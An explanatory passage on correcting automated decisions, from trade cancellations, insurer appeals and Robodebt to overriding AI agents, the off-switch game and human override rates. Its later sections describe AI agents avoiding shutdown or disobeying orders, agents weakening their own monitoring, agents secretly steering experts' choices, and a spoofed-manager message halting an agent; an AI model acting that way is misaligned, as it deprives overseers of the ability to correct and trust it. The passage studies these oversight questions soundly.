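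An organisation that allows reversals has five choices to make. It first has to decide which decisions it can undo, since an exchange can cancel a trade but a hospital can't cancel an operation. It then decides who may ask for a reversal, which could include officials who spot an error as well as the people directly involved. It also has to set a deadline, and a short one protects people who have relied on the outcome, while a long one helps those who discover a mistake late. The fourth choice is whether the decision stands during the review, which can matter more than the final ruling to someone who has lost their income. Finally, the organisation must decide who pays for the harm that a reversal causes or fails to repair.

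### Cancelling trades at clearly wrong prices

US stock exchanges can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, meaning those made at prices far from the market's. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, applies a similar rule to off-exchange trades in listed shares. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* gives the thresholds below, which are set as distances from a reference price, normally that of the last sale before the trade.

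| What traded | Threshold from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. | Threshold at other times |
|---|---|---|
| A share priced at $25 or less | 10% | 20% |
| A share priced above $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| A share priced above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

If a share last sold for $40 and someone sells it for $35 at eight in the morning, FINRA can cancel the trade because the price is 12.5% below the last sale. A sale at $37 would stand, even if the price was a typing error.

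The threshold is much higher when a fault affects many securities, even though the total losses may be larger. More people will have relied on those trades, and the rule cites the need for "immediate finality" as a reason for treating such events differently.

Most trades made during normal hours can no longer be reviewed, because price bands stop shares from trading far from their recent average. The daytime thresholds in the table apply only to securities without price bands. Trades in other shares can still be reviewed in a few situations, such as when the bands were unavailable or a trade went through after the exchange had declared a halt.

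The deadlines for reviewing trades are short. MIAX's *Clearly Erroneous Error Review or Appeal* (2023), a form for the exchange's members, allows 30 minutes from the trade to request a review and 30 minutes from the ruling to appeal. A FINRA officer can also act without a request, generally within 30 minutes of learning about the trade and no later than the start of trading the next day. An older version of FINRA's rule, *11890. Clearly Erroneous Transactions*, gave officers until 3 p.m. the next day and let them change a trade's terms as well as cancel it.

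The officer can take other facts into account, such as company news or a recent trading halt, but not when five or more securities are involved. Anyone who loses out from a cancellation can usually appeal, but not if FINRA made the ruling jointly with an exchange, presumably because a successful appeal could leave a trade cancelled in one place and valid in another. The rule offers no compensation to a trader who has already resold the shares.

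### The cut-off chosen after the flash crash

The exchanges had much more freedom to cancel trades on 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel those trades and let the rest stand.

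Nobody knew during the crash that the cutoff for cancelling trades would be a 60% fall in price. Someone who sold a $40 share for $15.60, a fall of 61%, got it back, but someone who sold it for $16.40, a fall of 59%, did not. IFM (2011), a financial education institute, reported that about 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more were exchange-traded funds, which usually hold baskets of shares.

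The rules at the time, already announced in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 10-04*, set minimum thresholds that a trade had to meet before officials could cancel it. But a buyer couldn't know from these minimums whether officials would choose a stricter cut-off after seeing the damage.

This uncertainty could make a crash worse. FOW reports that when some firms' trading programs shut down automatically, their staff had to decide whether to restart them. They worried, among other things, that the exchanges might cancel their trades. A firm that bought at a low price and resold could end up like the trader in the $40 example. Staying out was safer for the firm, but a crash ends sooner if people are willing to buy.

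The Chicago Mercantile Exchange cancelled no trades that day, according to congressional testimony by its chairman, Duffy (2010). Its five-second pause had interrupted the fall in futures prices, and its preliminary review found no trades that appeared erroneous. A halt can reduce the number of trades an exchange later has to reverse.

Regulators moved to fixed thresholds within months. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) approved FINRA's rule on 10 September, and Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* lists the exchanges that received approval for corresponding rules the same day. When it announced the rules, the SEC criticised the process used in May as opaque and argued that traders could manage their risks better if they knew in advance which trades would stand.

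A 30% threshold would have cancelled more trades on 6 May than the 60% one did. More buyers would have lost their bargains, but they would have known the risk when they bought. However, officials can no longer adjust the threshold to suit an unusual event. In 2022 the SEC made the thresholds permanent and narrowed the circumstances in which a trade can be reviewed.

### Patients who appeal against an insurer

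A stock exchange can afford a 30-minute deadline because traders watch prices all day. A patient may be too ill to open the letter.

Around 33 million Americans, most of them over 65, were in Medicare Advantage plans in 2024. These are private health plans that the government pays for. Many treatments need the insurer's approval in advance, and insurers increasingly use AI to review the requests. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, counted 4.1 million requests that insurers refused in full or in part. This figure covers all refusals, whether or not an algorithm had a role.

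Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the refusals (about 470,000), but 80.7% of those appeals (about 380,000) succeeded at least partly.

The 81% success rate suggests that the people hearing appeals don't simply confirm the first decision. It doesn't show how well the whole process works, because nobody reviewed the other 3.6 million refusals. If all of those were correct, about 9% of all refusals were wrong. If they were wrong as often as the challenged ones, the figure is 81%, and about 2.9 million patients with good cases never appealed. The true figure is probably in between, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

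Some appeals also succeed because missing paperwork is supplied. If an insurer refuses a request because the doctor forgot to attach a scan, then approves it when the scan arrives, both decisions may have been right, even though the patient had to wait.

An insurer could profit from this pattern. Suppose it wrongly refuses 100 treatments that cost $1,000 each. At the 2024 rates, 11 or 12 patients would appeal and about nine would win. The insurer would pay $9,000 and keep $91,000, less the cost of handling the appeals. It could also truthfully say that it reverses most of the refusals that patients appeal.

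The same reasoning weakens a claim in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that the company used it to cut off nursing care too early, and that it had a 90% error rate because patients won about nine in ten appeals. But that figure covers only the refusals that patients appealed, which by the families' own account were a tiny share. UnitedHealth replied that the tool guides its staff and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

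A better way to measure the error rate would be to have independent doctors examine a random sample of refusals that nobody had appealed. With 400 cases, the estimate would normally be within about five percentage points of the true figure.

Regulators can also make review depend less on the patient's persistence. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. This doesn't happen automatically in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, or in the insurance marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that among the largest insurers in 2025, 67% of appeals succeeded in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplaces. A government inspector has suggested that the prospect of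 independent review leads insurers to take the first appeal more seriously. The three groups differ in many other ways, so the figures only weakly support this.

A refusal to cover treatment normally stands while the patient appeals. Patients who can pay for it themselves can claim the money back later, but others must go without, and winning the appeal won't restore weeks of missed rehabilitation.

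### What it took to reverse Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year.

For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. She correctly reports that she now earns nothing. Her income for the year is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight, so the system calculates that she failed to report A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. If recipients couldn't explain the difference to the department's satisfaction, the department demanded repayment and often added a 10% fee. The law required it to use their actual income in each fortnight.

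In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court decision approving compensation, Beach (2026) recorded that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from their benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

Many people who appealed to a tribunal succeeded. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 decisions that questioned the use of averaging and about 114 that accepted it. Averaging therefore failed in 79% of these cases, almost the same as the success rate of Medicare Advantage appeals. But 431 decisions are only about one for every thousand people affected.

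Each successful appeal helped one person but left the method in use. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, and the department didn't challenge them at a higher level or follow them in other cases. In May 2018 an internal recommendation warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Fixing the error for everyone took a class action, a public inquiry and a second settlement.

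| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The scheme starts |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member rules that averaging is unlawful |
| November 2019 | The scheme ends and the class action begins |
| June 2021 | A court approves a settlement of about A$112 million |
| July 2023 | A Royal Commission publishes its report |
| June 2026 | A court approves up to A$548.5 million more |
| Mid-2028 | Lawyers expect to make individually assessed payments |

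The government refunded or cancelled the unlawful debts, which together with the two settlements came to about A$2.4 billion. The budget package that introduced the scheme was meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Repairing harm also takes much more work than returning money. The second settlement sets aside up to A$60 million for administration. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so administration could cost up to A$480 per claimant. Many of them will choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, which the lawyers expect to make by March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who want compensation for their individual losses must provide evidence and wait longer.

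Complications remain even after the court's approval. Compensation can count as income and reduce a person's benefits, so the government planned a law to prevent this, as AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company that funded the lawsuit has appealed over its share.

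Some of the harm was permanent. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts. The settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died in connection with the debts, and the judge said no amount of money could be adequate for the suffering.

Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024. The new one must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions and report patterns of error to ministers, and it can compel a department to attend hearings. Kyrou, who led the old tribunal, thinks these powers and duties would have forced action on the problem by March 2017.

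A department may not follow a tribunal's interpretation of the law when it reviews past decisions. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on another method of calculating welfare debts. Two months later, the responsible department announced that it would review the affected debts using its own interpretation instead. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), which urges departments to learn from the appeals they lose, reports this in a postscript.

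### A point that nobody could restore

Robodebt left records, so the government could at least work out whom it owed money. In some other cases, nobody can establish what the right outcome would have been.

In 2025 the Wimbledon tennis championships replaced line judges with cameras and software that call balls out automatically. On 6 July, operators accidentally switched the system off on part of Centre Court for one game. It missed three calls. The umpire didn't know it was off and made two of them himself, according to the BBC's *'Human error'*.

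The third was a shot by Sonay Kartal that landed well beyond the line. Her opponent, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, stopped playing, and an out call would have won Pavlyuchenkova the game. The umpire stopped the match, made a phone call, and then had the players replay the point. Kartal won the replayed point and later the game, though Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

A replay is fair in that it gives both players another chance, but it takes the point away from the player who had already won it. Suppose that Pavlyuchenkova wins 60% of the points on her serve, and that losing the replayed point would make the score deuce, where a player must go two points ahead to win the game. She would then have about an 88% chance of winning a game she should already have won.

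Under the rules, the umpire makes the call if the system fails, and orders a replay only if he can't tell where the ball landed. Pavlyuchenkova said the umpire told her afterwards that he had seen the ball land out, and she suggested he might have been scared to make such a big decision. If he did see it land out, he had the authority to correct the result at once but didn't use it.

The organisers had also made mistakes harder to correct by scrapping the earlier procedure for reviewing line calls on a replay (Associated Press, 2025). Two days later, another system error led to a replayed point in a quarter-final (RNZ, 2025). For 2026 the tournament introduced video review of certain umpiring decisions, such as whether a ball had bounced twice, but players still couldn't challenge the automatic line calls (Reuters, *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology*, 2026).

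An organisation that plans to correct mistakes afterwards needs to keep evidence that doesn't come from the system under review. If a bank's only record of a payment is the AI's risk score, a reviewer can't work out what a careful clerk would have decided.

### Can fast correction replace checks beforehand?

In *The red flag for AI?*, Matt Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, argues that people can usually reverse an AI decision after it has taken effect. He compares human review of every AI decision to a British law of 1865 that made a person walk ahead of each motor vehicle with a red flag. The check reduces the danger but also removes the speed that makes the machine useful. He would rather test systems before use, monitor them, halt them when they misbehave, and give people a quick way to contest and correct decisions.

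The Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, takes the opposite view. In a 2025 resolution that Palmer quotes, it states that human oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek a remedy only after a decision has affected them.

The disagreement comes down to how much harm a later correction removes. As before, e is the chance that a decision is wrong, h the chance that a check catches the error and c the cost of the check. Let L be the harm if nobody ever corrects the error, a the share of wrong decisions that somebody gets corrected afterwards, and r the share of the harm that a correction removes. If the check doesn't spoil any correct decisions, it is worth adding when

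e·h·L·(1 − a·r) > c.

Suppose 2% of decisions are wrong, each error does £1,000 of harm, and a check costing £5 per decision catches 80% of the errors. If people get 90% of the errors that take effect corrected, and each correction removes 95% of the harm, the check is worth £2.32 per decision, which is less than it costs, so Palmer is right. If they get only 10% corrected, it is worth £14.48. If the harm is irreversible, correction removes none of it, and the check is worth £16 however good the appeals process is.

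Palmer accepts the point about irreversible harm. For a "small class" of decisions that seriously affect someone, he would keep a human who can hear the person and change the outcome. But this class may not be small, since Medicare Advantage insurers refuse millions of requests a year, and many of these refusals could delay treatment that a patient needs.

His argument also depends on people noticing errors and challenging them, which most patients don't. An organisation can partly make up for this by looking for errors itself and reversing all similar cases together, as the exchanges did in 2010 without waiting for each seller to complain. Relying on this is risky, though. In the Robodebt case, the department kept using its method despite hundreds of tribunal decisions against it.

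A human check beforehand might have caught many of those errors. Kyrou explains that before Robodebt, staff reviewed the cases with the largest discrepancies and often asked the person or their employer for more information. The scheme saved money by removing that step.

Palmer also suggests having a different AI model check decisions instead of a person. If this check cost 5p instead of £5, it would be worthwhile in the example even with an excellent appeals process. It would help less if the two models tended to make the same mistakes, and neither model can phone a former employer unless someone has given it the means to do so.

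### Reversals at the bank

A bank can reverse a wrongful freeze much more easily than the release of a fraudulent payment, because the customer soon notices that a payment hasn't arrived and the bank still has the money. A fraud victim may not notice for days, and by then the money is often gone.

| Choice | Wrongful freeze | Released fraud |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank can undo | The freeze, but not a purchase lost because of it | Only the part of the money it can still trace and recover |
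| Who may ask | The customer or any employee | The customer, any employee or another bank |
| Deadline | None, but requests go in order of urgency | None, but the chance of recovery falls by the minute |
| What happens meanwhile | The payment stays frozen | The receiving bank holds whatever is left |
| Who pays | The bank compensates the customer | Usually the two banks |

The last entry reflects British rules that took effect in October 2024. Banks must reimburse most customers whom a fraudster has tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. The reimbursement compensates the victim but does not recover the money from the fraudster.

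Partial recovery hardly changes how sure a clerk should be that a payment is legitimate before releasing it. If a fraud costs £1,000 and a wrongful freeze costs £20, she needs to be 98% sure when the bank can't recover any of the money, and 97.6% sure when it can expect to recover a fifth. The bank would have to expect to recover £820 before 90% was enough.

A bank can let its AI freeze payments without prior approval and correct mistakes afterwards, but it should check payments before releasing them. A house deposit close to its deadline is an exception, because a clerk has to review it in time to save the purchase.

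## Overriding AI agents

So far the bank's AI has made one decision at a time, freezing a payment or letting it through. Suppose the bank now gives the job to an AI agent, a system that plans a series of steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software. Managers tell it to deal with a suspected fraud ring. Within minutes the agent has frozen 40 accounts, cancelled their cards and asked other banks to hold money already transferred to them. It then starts writing to the customers.

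A clerk who thinks the agent has frozen the wrong people's accounts first needs a list of everything it has done. Pressing "release" unfreezes an account but doesn't restore the card, and another bank may keep holding the money until somebody withdraws the request to hold it.

Stopping an agent halfway can be worse than letting it finish or never starting it. Suppose an agent has frozen 40 customers' bank accounts, and a clerk halts it before it writes to any of them. The customers can't get to their money and haven't been told why. If one of the accounts pays a company's wages, and the agent was about to exempt it, the staff go unpaid.

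An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which publicly describes how the company's models should behave, warned that some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, can be impossible to reverse. It also told models to "default to inaction" when two of its highest-ranking rules conflict. That is sensible before an agent starts a plan, but doing nothing partway through may cause harm. The bank's engineers could divide the agent's work into stages after which it can safely stop, such as freezing one account and telling its owner, so that an ordinary stop takes effect at the end of a stage.

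Agents can also do a great deal while people are reacting. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed. Automated monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run went on for another 2.5 hours. Over the whole period, an agent that takes one step every two seconds would take about 5,000 steps. Nearly all the delay came after the review had begun, so a faster alert would hardly have helped.

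An AI agent can argue for its decision, while a fraud-scoring system gives the reviewer only a number. The agent's argument is useful when it points her to a fact she can check, but often it is all she sees. If the agent has confused two customers with the same name, its summary will repeat the mistake in fluent prose, and she will discover it only by opening the original records.

### The off-switch game

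An agent that plans ahead may also have a reason to avoid being switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with a fixed goal can't achieve that goal once somebody has switched it off, so staying on helps with almost any goal, even if nobody programmed the machine to protect itself.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. It models a game between a person and a robot, which stands for any AI system. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. Its goal is to get her the best outcome, but it is unsure what she wants, so it can only assign probabilities to the possible values of U.

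1. The robot moves first. It can act at once without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait.
2. If it waits, the person either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off.
3. An action that goes ahead is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. For now, the person always knows which it is.

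| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, because the person prevents a loss of 10 in 40% of cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

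The robot in the game has a reason to keep its off switch because the person tends to use it when something is wrong. If the switch instead stopped half of all actions at random, good or bad, waiting would be worth only 1.

Real people make mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so waiting is worth

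0.6·10·(1 − ε) − 0.4·10·ε = 6 − 10ε.

Waiting is worth more than 2 only if the person's error rate, ε, is below 0.4. It is worth 5 if the person errs 10% of the time, and 1, the same as the lightning, if the person errs half the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed, more realistically, that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their formula, a person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means a more erratic person. If β is 5, the person misjudges an action worth 10 about 12% of the time and one worth 1 about 45% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any kind of human error and any beliefs the robot has, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

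People who review an AI agent's decisions often have less information than the agent does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers this case, in which even a perfectly rational person can make the wrong choice. A robot that shares her goals may sometimes get her a better result by acting without waiting for her decision.

### Why a confident machine has less reason to defer

The robot in the game defers because it is unsure. Let p be the probability it gives to the action being good, with the same stakes of +10 and −10. Acting at once is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10ε. When p is at least one half, waiting is better only if

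ε < 1 − p.

The robot should defer to a person only if that person is less likely to make a mistake than the robot estimates it is. If the robot is 60% sure it is right, it should defer to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time. If it is 99% sure, it should defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time, and very few bank clerks are that accurate.

Higher stakes give the robot a little more reason to wait. If a bad action costs 100 instead of 10, a robot that is 99% sure should wait for anyone who errs less than about 9% of the time. But the reason to wait still disappears as the robot's confidence approaches 100%.

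Sometimes a machine is right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. But a machine with bad judgement could reach the same conclusion about a competent adult.

Critics of the game call a related difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. A machine might observe people until it can learn nothing more from them about their wishes. Even if it is still uncertain, asking them won't help, so it calculates that it should act on its best estimate. If that estimate is wrong, people can no longer correct it by objecting.

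One approach is to make the machine interpret orders more carefully. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. If the second robot has a perfect model of the person, it can always do better because it can disregard orders given by mistake.

An AI agent with an imperfect model of what people value may disobey when it shouldn't. Suppose a bank's agent freezes accounts and considers fraud losses and staff time, but not hardship. Clerks keep telling it to unfreeze the accounts of people who need to buy food. The agent's model provides no reason for these orders, so the agent infers that the clerks are careless and gives less weight to their next order.

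Milli and colleagues found that a robot is less obedient than it should be when its model of human preferences leaves out something people care about, and more obedient when the model includes irrelevant things. Designers who want the robot to err towards obedience should therefore give it the more complex model. The researchers also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing something. If it uses one standard method to estimate preferences, it should nearly always obey a person's first order. If it calculates that it should disobey that order, its model is probably wrong, and it should become more obedient.

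That is an improvement, but the robot's calculations still determine when it obeys. Ryan Carey pointed out in a 2018 paper that a programming error in what the robot learns from could remove its reason to follow a shutdown command. He wanted shutdown to depend on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, carefully checked part of the system works correctly.

### A rule that ignores the machine's confidence

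Designers could instead require the machine to wait no matter how sure it is. Suppose a robot estimates a 95% chance that it is right, and the person reviewing its actions errs 10% of the time. The table shows the average value per action, depending on how often the robot is actually right.

| | Robot is right 95% of the time | Robot is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 9 | 2 |
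| Always waits | 8.5 | 5 |

By its own estimate, the robot should act at once. Making it wait loses 0.5 if that estimate is correct and gains 3 if the robot is badly overconfident. The rule that it must wait is therefore worthwhile if the chance that it is badly overconfident is more than one in seven (0.5 / 3.5). The designers have to judge that chance from tests and past results, because an overconfident robot is likely to underestimate it.

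If each wait carries a penalty of 1, the calculation changes, and a fixed rule is worthwhile only when the chance of overconfidence exceeds 43%. A fixed rule therefore makes most sense for stopping an agent and for a few dangerous steps, and much less sense for requiring permission each time it opens a file.

An agent that always stops on request is also safer than one that always does what it is told. Someone who wrongly stops the bank's agent causes delay and perhaps some half-finished work, but someone who can make it carry out any order can empty an account. An agent could refuse an order to empty an account and still accept every legitimate request to stop.

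### What OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models that take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human oversight.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) compares the new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec with the August edition, which already barred models from making it a goal to avoid shutdown. The new edition adds a separate principle on supporting human oversight and correction. This principle is at the "root" level, so no instruction in a conversation can override it.

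Under this principle, a model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut it down, and pause or abandon a task when they say so. It may not hide relevant information or evade monitoring, directly or indirectly. The same applies to human control over future models. If it disagrees with a decision, it should raise its concerns through a legitimate channel where one exists.

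Under the principle, the model's judgement also counts as fallible even when the model is confident, and it doesn't take precedence over legitimate decisions by the people responsible. This is much closer to the fixed rule than to the off-switch game, where the robot waits only if it calculates that waiting is better.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the new section but criticises OpenAI for moving the principle on controlling side effects from the root level to one that users can explicitly override. An agent's side effects can affect people who never agreed to them, such as staff whose wages come from a frozen account, so the bank should set its own limits on them.

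Authority over an agent is also divided between companies. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. A bank that builds its agent on OpenAI's model needs to decide which of its staff may stop the agent. Otherwise a fraudster posing as a manager in a message might get it to abandon an investigation.

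Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes the values and character the company wants them to have. The version published in January 2026 asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Claude may express disagreement and decline to take part in something it judges to be wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to prevent people from correcting or stopping it.

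Anthropic wants Claude to prioritize oversight even when it is confident in its own reasoning, because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without anyone noticing, including the model itself. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules are easier to test, but character may help more in situations no rule covers. The two documents' guidance on accepting a stop is much the same.

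Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). In October 2026, OpenAI also disclosed cases in which its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

Like a reactor's manual controls, the means of stopping an agent should not depend on the system being stopped. At the bank, a manager's stop has to work even if the agent ignores it, misunderstands it or has a good argument against it. The bank can still ask the agent to finish its current stage and report what remains, and use the independent stop if the agent doesn't comply or if waiting would be dangerous.

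### Which decisions stay with people

The companies that build AI agents also use them to do AI research. Pistillo and colleagues call the gradual transfer of this work to AI "Handoff" and divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. They consider the transfer of the first nearly complete. Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026. By then Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the result.

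People review very little of AI agents' work. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of that work a week, and after AI filters them further, staff examine about 50. That may be enough in normal conditions, since most of the work is routine and many flags are false alarms, but it leaves little capacity for an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that at the normal rate, staff would take years to clear 5,000 flags from a single incident, though they could presumably speed up.

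Companies also face pressure to remove the remaining human steps, because a company that keeps its human checks could fall behind one that drops them. Anthropic found that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If the agents' own work takes the other 20%, removing every wait would make the sessions five times as fast.

Decision-making is the part of AI research that has shifted least to agents. People still set the overall direction and approve the most consequential steps, such as releasing a model. However, Pistillo and colleagues found it unclear which decisions companies have committed to leaving to people as agents improve. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring human review and approval of "certain decisions", but has not said which ones.

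Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to develop a reporting standard. Companies would disclose which decisions they reserve for people, how they make sure those people form their own judgement, and every time an agent made a reserved decision anyway. Reserved decisions could include starting a large training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, shutting down agents, and weakening the oversight of agents. To check whether people judge independently, a company could report how often staff reject deliberately flawed proposals, a form of seeded case.

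A list alone would be easy to satisfy. A company could reserve the decision to release a model for its chief executive while agents chose the safety tests, ran them, summarised the results and drafted the recommendation. The chief executive would have formal authority, but the agents would have much of the real authority. Pistillo and colleagues, who cite Aghion and Tirole for this reason, intend their second disclosure to expose the problem.

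They also cite a 2026 trial by Anthropic researchers on how agents affect experts' judgement calls in research. In 86% of cases, people chose the option their agent had been secretly assigned to favour. Some would have chosen that option anyway, so the agents changed fewer than 86% of the decisions. If there were two equally attractive options, for example, about half of people would have chosen the favoured one by chance. A rise from 50% to 86% would still be a large effect.

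The off-switch game shows why such influence matters. Suppose a reviewer approves 86% of an agent's proposals regardless of whether they are good or bad, which is no better than blocking 14% at random. In the original example, waiting for the reviewer would then be worth 1.72 (0.86 × 2), less than the 2 gained by letting the agent act at once.

People may also find it harder to judge agents' proposals as the agents become more capable. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits might keep human approval meaningful for longer, but they wouldn't help a reviewer who has only the agent's summary and five minutes to read it.

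The bank could reserve a few decisions for people, such as closing a customer's account, restarting the agent after a stop and changing the limits on what it may do. As with frozen payments, the reviewer would record a view before reading the agent's argument, but here they would base that view on the original records.

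## Keeping reviewers able to override, and testing that they do

Reviewers tend to use their override rights less over time. A bank can give its reviewers the original records, the authority to refuse and enough time to think, and still find two years later that they approve nearly everything. Some of the clearest examples of this decline come from public services.

### How often officials overrule the machine

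In 2014, job centres in Poland began using a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, based on 24 pieces of information about each person. The group determined what help someone could apply for. About 30% were put in a group that job centres offered little help in practice.

Staff could reject the computer's choice, but early statistics suggested that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. They probably did not agree with all the other decisions, since 44% of job centres in an official evaluation called the profiling useless in their daily work. Staff mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or even banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

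The national figure also hid large differences between offices. In many, the computer in effect decided, while in others staff treated the score as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted it to suit what the unemployed person wanted. The study *How Context Matters* found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how these caseworkers oversaw the system. Earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human attention and reasoning. The government decided to abolish the system by the end of 2019.

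Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending, and the estimate informs decisions about parole and temporary leave. About 100 staff members, called "validators", decide whether the tool's risk level fits the person. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a Catalan justice official said that validators agree with the tool in at least 95% of cases. The magazine Telos, citing the newspaper La Vanguardia, reports that they disagreed with it in 3.2% of 89,638 uses since 2009.

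Official figures from 2014 show that RisCanvi gave a medium or high rating to 77% of the prisoners who reoffended, but also to 43% of those who did not. Because reoffenders were a small minority, over four in five of these ratings went to people who did not reoffend.

A medium rating is not a prediction that somebody will reoffend, and validators often can't tell who will either, so we can't conclude that they approved thousands of mistakes. A reviewer can catch only the errors that the available evidence reveals, which may be a small share when the system is forecasting human behaviour. Frequent agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were good. An audit of RisCanvi found "substantial deficiencies" in its reliability (Desmarais, 2024, *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*).

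Spanish police use another tool, VioGén, to score the risk that a woman will suffer further violence from a partner or former partner. They are taught to overrule it when the evidence warrants, but they accept its scores about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). A judicial review of 98 killings found that 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk.

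Those 55 deaths show that a missed override can be fatal, but not how often a low score is wrong, because the review covered only cases that ended in a killing. Of all the women with a low score, about 14% reported further harm. *El Estado algorítmico* argues that automation bias and institutional caution lead officials to set aside their own judgement when they use VioGén and RisCanvi. The argument fits the figures, but it is based on legal and technical documents, not on tests of what the officials would have decided alone.

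### Why reviewers stop overriding

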